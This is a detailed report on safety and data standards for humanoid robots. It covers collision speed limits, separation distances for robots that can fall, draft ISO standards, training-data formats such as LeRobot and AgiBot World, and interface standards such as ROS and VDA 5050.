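### From a pain limit to a speed limit

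Engineers cannot program a robot to stop at the onset of pain, so they convert the force limit into a maximum speed. Zanella and colleagues reconstruct the calculation. It treats the robot and the part of the body it hits as two masses, with a spring between them for the soft tissue. The robot's energy compresses the spring until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. If *F* is the maximum force, *k* the stiffness of the tissue, and *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ the effective masses of the robot and the body part, the highest permissible speed is

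*v* = (*F* / √*k*) × √(1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ)

For an impact to the chest, ISO/TS 15066 gives a maximum force of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a body mass of 40 kilograms. With these values, a robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may move at up to about 0.63 metres per second. The specification's formula does not cover a person who has a wall behind them and cannot recoil. For that case, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body's mass as infinite, which lowers the limit to 0.56 metres per second.

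The robot's effective mass is harder to determine. ISO's rule of thumb is half the mass of the moving parts plus the load. This is reasonable for an arm on a fixed base, because the parts near the base barely move, but Zanella and colleagues point out that it overestimates the mass in some positions, making the robot needlessly slow, and underestimates it in others, making the robot dangerous. The rule suits a walking humanoid less well because its whole body moves towards the person. If all 66 kilograms of an average humanoid count, the permissible speed for contact with the person's chest falls to about 0.35 metres per second, roughly a quarter of walking pace.

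The allowed speed also depends on the size of the contact area. A wide, padded surface spreads the force of a collision and lowers the pressure, so the robot may move faster until it reaches the limit on total force. The robot's tools and load also count. A rounded hand may stay within the pressure limit when empty but exceed it when holding a crate with a metal corner.

### Keeping a distance from a robot that can fall

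Another way to protect people is to stop the robot before anyone reaches it. ISO/TS 15066 and its successor call this speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot must stop if that distance becomes too short. The minimum distance is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d*ₛ + *C*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ is the time the system takes to react, *t*ₛ is the time the robot takes to stop, *d*ₛ is how far it travels while stopping, and *C* is a margin for sensor error and for hands reaching towards the robot. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed usually assumed for industrial workers. The robot approaches at 1.0 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The margin *C* adds 0.2 metres.

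- The person walks 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres.
- The robot moves 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 metres before it reacts.
- It moves 0.2 metres while stopping.
- With the margins, the minimum distance is 1.3 metres.

This calculation works if the danger ends when the robot stops, but a two-legged robot falls when its power goes off. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives an average height of 1.63 metres for current models. A robot that tall can hit someone about that far from its feet, so adding its height to the calculation increases the distance from 1.3 to 2.9 metres. If the fall takes a second and the person keeps walking towards the robot, they cover another 1.6 metres, so the safe distance becomes about 4.5 metres, which is wider than most warehouse aisles.

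The contact limits would not help either. A 66-kilogram robot with its centre of mass halfway up its height releases about 530 joules when it falls to the floor. The chest limits in ISO/TS 15066 correspond to about 1.6 joules stored in the tissue. Only part of the robot's energy would go into a person it landed on, but even one per cent would be more than three times the limit.

The robot could keep its power on and crouch or sit down before switching off. Machine designers already distinguish cutting power at once from bringing a machine to rest first. But a controlled crouch requires working sensors, motors and balance software, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the emergency stop. The balance software also becomes part of the safety system and has to be as reliable as the rest of it. One way to meet ISO 10218-1 is to show that a safety function will fail dangerously less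 than once in about 2.3 million hours. Engineers can calculate this for relays and simple circuits from known failure rates, but they have no comparable method for balance software that a robot has learned in a simulator.

Fences avoid the problem, but they also give up much of the benefit of a machine built to move through human workplaces.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

ISO 25785-1 is intended to address these hazards. ISO defines the robots it covers as ones that could become unstable without power, so the old premise that an unpowered machine is safe does not hold for these robots. Because the definition is based on this hazard rather than on shape, a humanoid on a broad, stable base would probably fall outside the standard.

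The draft excludes several likely uses. It does not cover robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, so a maker could not use it to certify a humanoid that a person always steers remotely. It also leaves out the hazards of freezers, underground sites, explosive atmospheres and nuclear facilities, although these are places where employers would most like to replace people. Nor does it cover homes, shops or hospitals.

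Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans a Part 2 on installing and using such robots in a particular workplace. Part 2 will matter at least as much, because whether a fall injures anyone depends on the width of the aisle, the slope of the floor and who is allowed nearby, and the manufacturer controls none of these.

Work began in mid-2025. ISO's *Robotics — Part 1*, a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute, dates a stage of the working draft to June that year. The committee draft of June 2026 still has to pass an enquiry vote and possibly a final vote, so publication before the second half of 2027 seems unlikely. European standards organisations are preparing to adopt the text. DIN's *Robotics* lists a project, begun in March 2026, for a joint German, European and international standard.

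The drafters are members of ISO/TC 299's Working Group 12. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* lists manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts among them, and says they debate the wording in meetings that last several days, with smaller groups resolving difficult points between meetings. Novanta, which supplies robot components, also takes part. Its account does not mention workers' representatives, who might have a different view of how often a robot should be allowed to fall.

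### What the IEEE study group recommended

Prather and Keller's report, the work of an IEEE study group, calls stability the main obstacle to widespread use of humanoids. A humanoid that tips over can harm someone it was not touching, and could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath. Nearly all current models have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. The group wants stability measures for robots in motion and ways to check them in realistic surroundings.

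It treats classification as the first step, because a purchaser or regulator must know what a robot can do before deciding which tests it needs. A shared scheme would relate humanoids to other robots and match their abilities to the risks of a particular use. The scheme would not need to define a humanoid by its appearance. A legged robot and a wheeled one may look alike from the waist up, but only the legged one is likely to fall when its power fails.

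The group's concerns about human interaction extend beyond contact limits. People may trust a lifelike machine too much and expect it to understand more than it does. In care homes and schools, this could lead to emotional dependence, or harm if someone relies on help that does not come. The group also notes that the current collaborative standard does not cover lifting an elderly person out of bed. The standard aims to keep contact brief and gentle, but a robot carer would have to hold the person firmly.

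The report proposes that ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. This would reduce duplication, but the three tasks are hard to separate. If ASTM tests stability by pushing a robot until it falls, ISO can set the minimum push a robot must withstand, but it cannot easily limit how far the robot's body reaches when it falls, because nobody will have measured that. The organisation that designs the test therefore decides part of the safety standard, even if another one sets the threshold.

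### Japan's care robots and ISO 13482

Japan also gained influence by paying for tests, though it tested machines more than people. From 2009 to 2013, its industrial research agency, NEDO, ran a project to bring care and assistance robots into practical use. It covered mobile robots that do chores, robots that people wear and robots that people ride. Engineers at the safety centre in Tsukuba could check how these robots behaved in collisions, on slopes and under electrical interference. They offered their experience to the ISO group drafting a standard for personal care robots.

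ISO published the result, ISO 13482, in February 2014. It covers three types of robot (mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers), which correspond closely to the Japanese project's categories. Japan achieved this without running the working group, which was convened by Gurvinder Virk, a British researcher.

Japanese companies were also ready for certification. Cyberdyne had its powered exoskeleton certified against a draft of the standard in 2013, and Panasonic obtained one of the first certificates under the finished version for Resyone, a bed with one half that turns into a wheelchair. These certificates did not lead to a large market. A national survey of more than 9,000 care institutions in 2019 found that only about a tenth had introduced any kind of care robot. No one can say how many they would have bought without the standard. But a certificate could only reassure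 a care home that a device was safe, and the home also had to believe it would save staff time.

Japan's influence on the text may not last either. The enquiry vote on a revised edition closed in November 2024, and the draft in ISO's *Robotics* (2024) contains no requirements for transporting people, so the new edition appears likely to drop the person carrier. A European catalogue gave March 2026 as the publication date but still listed the new edition as unpublished in April. Until it is published, makers of service robots must use a standard that predates the current generation of humanoids.

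### What the Chinese tests measure

The Chinese tests focus on ability. Four of the six national standards that take effect in April 2027 cover specific abilities, such as perception and motion control. The sector standard of June 2026 and CESI's benchmark, EIbench, also measure what a system can do. None of these eight documents is mainly about injury, although the national standards recommend that a robot slow down near people.

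Ability and safety overlap, since a robot that reliably notices people and keeps its balance will hurt fewer of them. But a score for completed tasks does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Suppose two robots each deliver 95 of 100 crates. When they fail, one stops and waits for help, while the other drops the crate or falls. A purchaser who relied on the score could choose the more dangerous robot. A better test would also record falls, dropped loads and the force of each unplanned contact.

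Simulation has a similar limitation. It lets a laboratory repeat thousands of encounters that would be too dangerous with real people, but its results depend on how well the programmers have modelled a slippery floor, a worn joint or a startled person. It is much more useful for finding failures than for proving that there are none.

China's version of ISO/TS 15066 already addresses physical harm from collaborative arms, and in December MIIT proposed mandatory standards on the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids. Drafters will need figures on falls, which the German data from Mainz do not include. China has the most humanoids and plans to collect accident reports, so it could become the first country to publish good measurements of how often humanoids fall and what happens to people nearby. If it does, other countries may find those measurements as hard to replace as the Mainz figures,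 and they should ask to see the raw data before adopting them.

### Updates, bystanders and children

All these tests assess a robot at one point in time. A humanoid's maker may change the model that controls it every few weeks, and retraining that improves its grip could also alter how it walks. ISO 10218-1, as quoted by Ferraro and colleagues, requires manufacturers to provide instructions for any tests "necessary after change of component parts", including software that can affect safety functions. The manufacturer therefore decides which tests are necessary. This is fairly clear for a new motor, but for a retrained model it may be impossible to tell in advance which behaviour has changed.

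Repeating every test would take a long time. As a rule of thumb, if a robot runs for *n* hours without failing, one can be 95% confident that it averages fewer than three failures per *n* hours. To show fewer than one fall per 10,000 hours, a laboratory would need 30,000 hours without a fall. That would take about 20 months with two robots running day and night. A manufacturer with 100 robots could do it in under two weeks, which gives large firms an advantage. Even at one fall per 10,000 hours, a warehouse with 100 robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, would have 50 falls a year.

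A more practical approach is to put fixed limits on speed and force in a separate system that the updates do not change. Inspectors then need to test that system only once. This works well for a robot arm, which the separate system can stop. It is less effective for a robot that has to keep balancing, because the learned controller may be the only thing that can lower it to the ground gently.

The limits also depend on assumptions about who will be near the robot. The German and Korean researchers tested healthy adults of working age, and the Korean volunteers were all men. Fraunhofer's doctors refused to allow tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could make someone lose consciousness, so the team estimated that limit. Most experiments also held the body part in place, so they could not show what happens when a painless push makes a frail person fall.

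ISO (2025) avoids part of this problem by excluding situations where the public has access from the scope of ISO 10218-2. That is reasonable for a factory with a locked door, where workers can learn what the robot does and where its stop button is. Shoppers are unlikely to know either, and they may not walk at the assumed 1.6 metres per second. If a child runs at 3 metres per second towards the robot in the earlier example, the minimum distance rises from 1.3 to 2.0 metres, even without allowing for a fall.

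ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft on requirements common to industrial and service robots, states that service robots can be used with people of "any age or ability". But ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers find children's pain thresholds by pressing a plunger against them until it hurts. Child crash-test dummies could help set limits for impacts, although they measure the risk of injury, not pain. Until someone does this work, a cautious standards committee would set much lower limits for places open to children, especially for the head. A five-year-old is about 1.1 metres tall, so a child's face may be level with the hands of a humanoid carrying a crate.

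## Standards for robot training data

Most new humanoids learn at least some of their behaviour from recordings, so what developers record affects the robots' safety before any laboratory tests them. If the recordings leave out falls and collisions, engineers cannot use them to teach a controller to avoid either. ISO and several Chinese committees are drafting rules for such data, but most researchers already share it in formats that no standards body has approved.

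### Why a recording needs its context

A robot recording is mostly numbers, such as the angle of every joint 30 times a second. An elbow reading of 0.8 is useless to anyone who does not know which robot produced it, whether the unit is degrees or radians, and which way the elbow bends as the number rises. *REKI* (2026), which describes a robot control model, reports that one dataset had an elbow joint with its sign reversed. To combine datasets for *RoboJEPA* (2026), researchers had to convert angles from degrees to radians, calculate hand positions that two collections lacked, and rescale the readings from a gripper that registered 0.83 when fully open. A wrong guess about any of these could make a robot reach in the wrong direction or close its hand too far.

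*FluxVLA Engine* (2026), a paper on a software platform for training robots, lists several ways that datasets can differ even when they share a file format, including camera order, control frequency, coordinate frames and the definition of an action.

Clock errors have the most direct bearing on safety. *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (Liu, Qin et al., 2026) gives the example of a person and a robot approaching each other at a combined 2 metres per second. If the timing is off by 100 milliseconds, the recorded gap between them is wrong by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres, so an apparent near miss of 0.15 metres could have been a collision. In the earlier example of separation monitoring, the closing speed was 2.6 metres per second, so the same timing error would make the gap wrong by 0.26 metres, which is more than the whole margin of 0.2 metres for sensor error and reaching hands.

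### One episode, field by field

Researchers call a recording of one attempt at a task an *episode*. Suppose the warehouse humanoid lifts a crate and drops it, and a human operator takes over. A useful episode would contain at least the following.

| Field | Example entry | What a later user cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Robot model, two arms with seven joints each, software version | Which joint each number describes |
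| Sensors | Head camera at 30 frames a second, force sensors in the wrists, calibration values | How an object in the image relates to its real position |
| Clock | Start time, time source, method of aligning the sensors | Whether an image and a joint angle belong to the same moment |
| Coordinate frame | Origin between the shoulders; x forward, y left, z up; metres | Where "0.8 metres forward" is |
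| Scene | Layout, lighting, a worker 2.3 metres away | Whether anybody was in danger |
| Task | "Put the crate on the conveyor" | What the robot was trying to do |
| Control | Learned controller for 14 seconds, then a human operator | Whether a movement was the robot's own |
| Movement | Measured and commanded position of each joint | Whether the robot did what its controller ordered |
| Outcome | Crate dropped, operator took over, nobody hurt | Whether another robot should copy the attempt |

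A 2025 draft from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association (SAIAS), *Requirement for humanoid robot operation task dataset data format*, includes most of these fields. It recommends the coordinate frame in the table, and its sample record includes the distance to the nearest person. But of the 14 fields it lists for describing an episode, only the timestamp and the task description are mandatory. Recording the outcome is optional, as is recording whether a human or an algorithm controlled the robot.

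The draft also shows how easy it is to apply conventions inconsistently. It sets radians as the unit for joint angles, but its sample record lists an angle of 45, which must be in degrees, since 45 radians would be more than seven full turns. It also writes the four numbers that describe an orientation in one order for the robot's body and another for its cameras, so software that assumed a single order would misread one of the two orientations.

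### The ISO draft and its authors

ISO 26264-1, the planned first part of an international series on humanoid datasets, has moved quickly. MTA collected British comments on the proposal until 3 December 2025, and DIN dates the start of the project to 9 January 2026. The project had a working draft in April, and the ballot on its committee draft, ISO/CD 26264-1, opened on 30 June, according to Albania's standards directorate. That is the latest recorded stage, so the enquiry vote is still to come.

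The draft covers data for training, validating and testing machine-learning models. Xuan Wu convenes the working group and judges whether its experts agree. Xiugong Qin leads the project and turns the experts' comments into text. Both are senior engineers at the Beijing Research Institute of Automation for Machinery Industry. Experts from other countries can object, but filling both roles from the same employer removes one check on the process.

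Wu and Qin also co-wrote *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics*, a June 2026 paper arguing for the project. All seven co-authors work at Chinese institutions, and Chinese national and local research programmes helped fund the work. The paper is advocacy by people with a stake in the standard, and the committee draft may differ from what they want. It reports no experiment in which robots learned better from data that followed the proposed rules. It does report that the time needed for one stage of building a dataset fell from 926 seconds to 26, but that saving came from automation software that three of the co-authors had helped develop, so it does not measure the effect of a standard.

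Liu and colleagues propose that every dataset carry three kinds of information:

- an *episode schema*, which describes the robot, scene, task, signals, movements, annotations and outcome
- a *physical-coherence record*, which states the clocks, synchronisation method, calibration, units and coordinate frames
- a *lifecycle record*, which covers the dataset's purpose, origin, processing, access conditions, versions, known limitations and failures

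The coherence record would require dataset owners to disclose which clock and coordinate frame they used, without requiring everyone to use the same ones. Others could then check what was disclosed. Countries will find this easier to accept than a single convention, but it leaves conversion to whoever uses the data. It would also allow a dataset with a timing error of 100 milliseconds, as long as the owner reported it.

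Later parts would add requirements for particular abilities. The part on manipulation would cover grasps, forces and contact with objects, and the part on locomotion would cover terrain, foot contact, disturbances, falls and recovery. The part on human–robot interaction would cover speech, gaze, gestures and distance, and the part on cognition and decision-making would record goals, plans, uncertainty and human interventions. This order has a drawback for safety because the general part is already before the committee, while the detailed rules on falls would have to wait for the part on locomotion. A maker could therefore claim to follow Part 1 before ISO had settled what counts as a fall.

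### Failures, privacy and access

An optional outcome field makes sense only if users can manage without knowing how an attempt ended. That may be true for a collection of skilled demonstrations, but nobody can estimate how often a robot falls if the data's owner kept only the successful attempts. Even a mandatory success label would be too coarse, because a robot can brush against a worker and still deliver its crate.

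Agibot has shown that more detailed labels are practical. On 1 September 2026, Agibot (2026) released 11,430 recordings of 14 factory and household tasks. They include complete attempts by its control software, 1,024 successful and 1,369 failed. Labels mark 5,795 segments in which the robot was in error and 10,684 in which a person intervened. The company had a technical reason to publish failures, because reinforcement learning, which trains a controller through feedback on its own attempts, needs them as well as successes. The announced labels also cover progress, completion and disturbances, but none is specifically for near misses with people. Labelling near misses would first require a definition, such as any approach closer than the minimum separation distance.

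Labels can also be lost when laboratories share data. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share AI models and data, the labels for errors and interventions are optional additions to a standard layout. Agibot supplies a script that copies long recordings into the simpler episodes that ordinary training software expects, but removes the added labels from the copy. The original is unchanged, but someone who received only the copy could not tell when a person had intervened.

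Privacy rules for training data can cover only the people who interact with a robot or everyone it records. Liu and colleagues mention privacy-sensitive signals mainly under human–robot interaction, but a robot that only carries crates also films everyone who walks past. ISO's general part includes privacy requirements for all humanoid datasets, which could protect these bystanders if the text doesn't treat them as just part of the scene. National rules may fill in the details. A companion SAIAS draft on dataset quality refers to Chinese standards on personal information and data classification, so another country that copied the draft would have to substitute its own standards. Privacy protections can also hinder accident research, because blurring a worker's face hides where they were looking, which might explain why they stepped in front of the robot.

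The lifecycle record would state who may use a dataset and on what terms. An outside safety researcher would then know whom to ask for access, but the owner could still refuse. The record applies to datasets, not to live data that a robot sends to its maker's servers, which raises separate questions.

### The formats that researchers already use

Google DeepMind's *Open X-Embodiment* was an early attempt to put all open robot data into one format. It combined recordings from 22 robots and 21 institutions in a format called RLDS, which stores each episode as a series of steps. Its code repository has not been updated in more than a year, but new projects still use the data, including REKI, which uses twelve of the datasets.

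Hugging Face's LeRobot combines a data format with software for recording data and training robots. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts et al., 2026) counts more than 16,000 public datasets from over 2,200 contributors by September 2025. *RIO* (2026), which presents rival robot software, says LeRobot has reached mainstream adoption. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) describes a robot model whose training recordings were first converted to LeRobot's format.

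AgiBot World 2026, which contains Agibot's failure labels, follows LeRobot's layout. Agibot is publishing it in five phases, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot's new dataset aims to push robots out of lab* (2026).

| | Open X-Embodiment | LeRobot | AgiBot World 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Collection in RLDS format | Format with software | Collection in LeRobot format with extra labels |
| Use | Over a million recordings, still a source for new models | Over 16,000 public datasets by September 2025 | About 55,000 downloads in a month |
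| Data licence | CC BY 4.0 | Each owner chooses | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |
| Main fields | Observations, actions, start and end of episode, reward | Robot state, actions, video, time, task | Same as LeRobot |
| Outcome | A reward value can mark success | No field in the standard layout | Optional labels for success, errors and interventions |

According to SourceForge's *Open X-Embodiment*, the Open X-Embodiment licence allows commercial use with credit. Agibot's licence forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version of the data to keep the same terms. Agibot's data therefore suits university research better than product development by competitors, which limits how much they will come to depend on it.

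LeRobot's openness can leave datasets poorly documented. A user's copy of DROID, a well-known collection of robot-arm recordings, contains 95,658 episodes, but the fields for its homepage and scientific paper read "More Information Needed" (myyzzzoooo, in *droid_v3*). A mandatory lifecycle record would help fill such gaps.

Hugging Face can also change the format without asking national standards bodies. *LeRobotDataset v3.0* describes a new version that packs many episodes into each file, whereas the old version used one file per episode. The company provides a converter, so most users can switch easily. AgiBot World 2026 still follows version 2.1, while GigaBrain-0.7 uses version 3.0.

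### Would a formal standard replace them?

The general part of ISO's standard will probably supplement the existing formats. It covers what a dataset's owner must plan and document, so a LeRobot dataset could presumably comply if its owner added the missing information.

The Shanghai draft borrows the file layouts it specifies. One example repeats phrases from AgiBot's (2025) description of an earlier release of AgiBot World, with some numbers changed. Another example uses LeRobot's structure, and an annex explains how to convert data to RLDS. The draft credits neither AgiBot nor LeRobot. The drafting notes by SAIAS (2025) list Xiaomi, UBTech and BYD as participants but not AgiBot, though the list is incomplete. A company's format can apparently enter a formal text just because the drafters found it a convenient example.

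A formal standard could change what people record if funders or buyers required it. Hugging Face would struggle to make thousands of volunteers label failed attempts, but a hospital or a ministry can refuse to pay for data without those labels. If the standard's drafters only describe current practice, they risk officially endorsing its omissions.

### China's training centres and data-quality drafts

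China is producing robot data on an unusual scale in centres where robots practise tasks in replicas of workplaces and homes. The Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) describes one centre with 16 full-size settings for work in factories, smart homes and elderly care. The state-owned Beijing innovation centre runs another with more than 150 robots in 40 configurations. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the innovation centre's training base has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data. That is about ten times as many hours as in the 2025 AgiBot World release.

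The delivered hours may not be public. The centre's open dataset, RoboMIND, contains more than 300,000 recordings of two-armed manipulation. The centre announced in September that downloads had passed 20 million, double the figure a month earlier. The download count does not measure how many laboratories trained a robot on the data, and a few heavy users could have caused the doubling.

Standards for this data include MIIT/TC08's November standards on training sites and data, and a draft on data quality from the AI subcommittee SC42. SESEC's early 2026 list also includes a draft national standard on data-generation platforms and a sector standard on data collection that was awaiting approval. Another committee, SAC/TC609, was researching a standard on the sources and components of high-quality datasets. CESI provides the secretariats for both TC609 and SC42, which should help keep their definitions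 consistent.

The definition of quality deserves the closest attention. If a centre is paid only for hours of successful demonstrations, its staff have little reason to keep a recording of a robot falling over. A quality standard could correct this by counting well-labelled failures as good data, or make it worse by treating every failed attempt as waste.

### Does data transfer between robot bodies?

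The volume of Chinese training data matters to foreign robot makers only if recordings of one robot can improve another, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that a model trained on the pooled dataset Open X-Embodiment beat the original methods in four of five cases where a robot had little data of its own. Where a robot already had plenty, the model did not beat one trained specifically for that robot. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) reports that training on pooled data often does little better than training on the target robot's data alone.

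Shared definitions in training data can greatly improve a robot's performance. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) tested a robot on four tasks, ten times each, using training data that demonstrated only related skills on a different robot. The robot succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts (55%) when the data described actions and hand positions in a uniform way. In two versions with parts of that uniform description removed, successes fell to three and five. The test was small, and the team applied the uniform description itself after others had collected the data. The result supports the drafters' view that shared definitions matter, but it also shows that a capable laboratory can create them without a standard.

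Humanoids, which have to balance, are a harder case. In *HEX* (2026), recordings from a Unitree G1 helped Tiangong, a humanoid with a different build. But preliminary training on only 10–20% of the available data reduced the success rate to zero, from 53.3% without it. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) found that pooled data helped four-legged robots but made two Unitree humanoids worse when it contained many poor attempts, though not when it was expert data. Makers therefore have a commercial reason, apart from safety, to label the quality of each attempt.

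Hand skills seem to transfer between robots more easily than balance does. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a model on videos of people using their hands, added a small amount of robot data, and obtained good results on the G1's three-fingered hand. A separately trained controller kept the robot upright. If balance remains specific to each body, a large collection of falls by one robot model may be little help in predicting how another will fall, and every maker will still need its own fall data.

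### Does the largest pool set the format?

It is unclear which pool of robot training data is the largest. NVIDIA says its own open collection is, with more than 350,000 real and simulated recordings, but AgiBot World passed one million recordings in 2025. The Beijing centre's pool might be the largest if measured in hours.

According to LeRobot's own statistics, by late 2025 hobbyists and small laboratories had contributed 9,126 datasets from the cheap SO-100 and SO-101 arms, which LeRobot supports directly. These contained about 137,000 episodes. The Franka Panda, an expensive research arm that LeRobot did not support, accounted for only 588 datasets but about 927,000 episodes, and people downloaded them three times as often. Cadene and colleagues explain that volunteers had converted the Panda data to LeRobot's format, which had more convenient software.

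A volunteer had to convert an early release of AgiBot World to LeRobot's layout, according to Hugging Face's *agibotworld v3 ee*, but Agibot used that layout itself for the 2026 edition. China's largest open collections have therefore not forced their file format on anyone so far.

The owner of a large pool of training data has more influence over what the files contain, including the tasks, the labels and above all the type of robot used. Because data transfers best between similar machines, a laboratory that relies on recordings from Agibot or Unitree humanoids has a reason to buy one or to build a robot with similar arms and hands. Chinese designs could therefore become the default for research robots, even if every recording used an American company's format.

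## Standards for interfaces, robot identity and remote control

A trained robot still has to work with equipment from other makers and respond to the people in charge of it. Existing interface standards specify in detail how to send a robot a command, but they give much less guidance on whose command takes priority or what a legged robot should do when told to stop.

### Five kinds of interface

An interface is any point where two parts of a system connect. A warehouse humanoid has at least five kinds, and its maker can follow a standard for one while ignoring standards for the others.

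| Interface | Main formal standard | What most people use |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors and tool mounts | ISO 9409-1, for wrist plates | The ISO plate on robot arms, makers' own designs on humanoids |
| Messages between software modules | Robotic Technology Component, from the Object Management Group | Robot Operating System (ROS 2) |
| Fleet commands | ISO 21423, published in October 2026 | VDA 5050 |
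| Cloud links | MQTT, a general message protocol (ISO/IEC 20922) | Makers' own cloud services |
| Software updates | General guidance on patching industrial systems (IEC 62443) | Makers' own update servers |

Humanoid robots have no common standard for their wrists yet, but one could come from China. According to 环球网's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026), the standard system MIIT/TC08 released in February covers dexterous hands and modules for movement, sensing and communication. The ITU focus group FG-EAI also has projects on connectivity.

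A bad software update can change the behaviour of every robot of a given model overnight, whereas a badly made connector may cause a robot to drop a crate. Yet updates are the least standardised of the five. Carmakers have an ISO standard for managing software updates, but robot makers have no close equivalent.

### RT-Middleware and ROS

Japan had an official international standard for robot middleware before ROS, the middleware most robot researchers now use, reached version 1.0. *Middleware* is software that carries messages between a robot's other programs, for example from the one that reads the camera to the one that moves the arm.

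Japan's NEDO agency funded the RT-Middleware project from late fiscal 2002 to fiscal 2004. The national research institute AIST, Matsushita Electric Works and the Japan Robot Association wanted companies to build robots from reusable software components (安藤, 神徳 and 末廣, 2013, *RTミドルウェアの展開*). The first version, OpenRTM-aist, came out in May 2005.

By then the project had taken its design to the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium that sets software standards. OMG asked for proposals in September 2005. AIST submitted one, the American company Real-Time Innovations submitted another based on its own product, and the two merged their proposals. OMG adopted the result in September 2006 and published it in April 2008. OMG's *RTC — Robotic Technology Component* still lists both organisations as contributors.

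The standard fixed only how components connect, so a company could keep the contents of its component secret. Ando and colleagues hoped that Japanese firms would lead the new market by using the platform first. Honda, Kawada and Toyota's logistics business used the technology. But following the standard did not guarantee that two products would work together, because OMG had standardised an abstract model that programmers could implement in different ways. Slides from OpenRTM, the project's website, list ten other implementations and mark three of them, including one from a South Korean national project, as incompatible with the original.

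ROS began at Stanford University in 2007, and the Californian robot company Willow Garage then took over its development. Version 1.0 appeared in January 2010, the same month as the first release of OpenRTM-aist that complied with the published OMG standard. By 2013 the Japanese team behind OpenRTM-aist acknowledged that ROS was flourishing. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) calls ROS 2, its successor, the de facto standard for robot software.

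RT-Middleware was open source too, so price does not explain the result. ROS came with programs that researchers needed immediately, for tasks such as mapping a room and planning an arm's movements. In 2010 Willow Garage also placed eleven of its PR2 robots with research groups, which could run each other's code because they had the same model of robot. A laboratory could add a new message type to ROS without asking anyone, whereas OMG took until September 2012 to publish the first revision of its standard. New users added programs that attracted others, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

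ROS 2 became the unofficial standard, but it usually carries its messages over DDS, another formal standard from OMG, though few users notice. Real-Time Innovations sells one of the main versions of DDS.

ROS also spread the assumption that everyone on a robot's network could be trusted. Its developers had laboratories in mind, where this was true, so the original version did not check who had sent a command. In 2018, researchers at Brown University reported finding more than 100 computers running ROS that anyone on the internet could reach. ROS 2 can authenticate and encrypt messages, but users have to switch this on. RT-Middleware had a commercial version certified for functional safety, which was meant to make certifying a whole robot cheaper, but a laboratory that wanted navigation software had little reason to pay for this version.

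### VDA 5050 and ISO 21423

VDA 5050 lets one control system direct mobile robots from several makers. Two German associations developed it, the VDA for carmakers and the VDMA for machine builders. The first full version came out in August 2019, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *VDA 5050 explained* (2021). The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology leads the technical work, and anyone can propose changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. Version 3.0 followed in spring 2026. It is the first version to take account of robots that plan their own routes, according to VDA (2026). The control system can now mark out one-way areas, for example, or areas that a robot needs permission to enter.

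The interface spread beyond Germany without a vote by any national body, because companies with mixed fleets did not want a separate control system for each make. The American-owned supplier Kollmorgen planned to add it to its fleet software in 2025, and Nvidia has built it into its own robot software. An American alternative from the non-profit MassRobotics only shares what each robot is doing and does not assign tasks. Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics Publishes Interoperability Standard for Autonomous Mobile Robots* quotes one of its organisers, who expected a master control for all robots to take some time.

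ISO/TC 299 started its own project in July 2023 and published the result on 14 October 2026, seven years after the first version of VDA 5050. ISO's *Robotics — Industrial mobile robots — Communications and interoperability* (2026) covers messages among robots, fleet managers, and other equipment such as lifts, automatic doors and alarms. Its scope is wider than that of VDA 5050, which leaves out links to buildings and other machines, but warehouses that already use VDA 5050 may still see little reason to switch.

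Neither document is a safety standard. ISO states that its text contains no safety requirements, and it assumes a workplace where everyone present is a working-age adult. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) excludes safety and cybersecurity, and does not divide responsibility among the operator, the robot's maker and the supplier of the control system.

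### What happens when an operator says stop

Suppose an operator in a warehouse control room sees a worker step into the path of a humanoid robot. The control system and the robot come from different companies, but both use VDA 5050, an interface written for driverless transport vehicles. A humanoid carrying crates could also use its messages.

The operator can pause the robot, which then keeps its order for later, or cancel the order. Either way, the control system sends a message to a broker, a server that relays it over the wireless network. VDA 5050 specifies "best effort" delivery for such commands, so the network protocol does not resend a lost message. The robot's operating mode determines whether the control system may stop the robot.

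| Operating mode | Who is in control | Can the control room pause the robot? | Can it cancel the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The control system | Yes | Yes |
| Semi-automatic | The control system, with a person at the robot setting its speed | Yes | Yes |
| Intervened | A person at the robot | No | Yes |
| Manual, service or teaching | A person at the robot | No | No |
| Starting up | Nobody yet | No | No |

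These rules protect a technician who has a hand inside the robot from someone starting it remotely. But they also prevent the control room from using this interface to stop the robot when a worker is steering it by hand and has not seen a person in the aisle.

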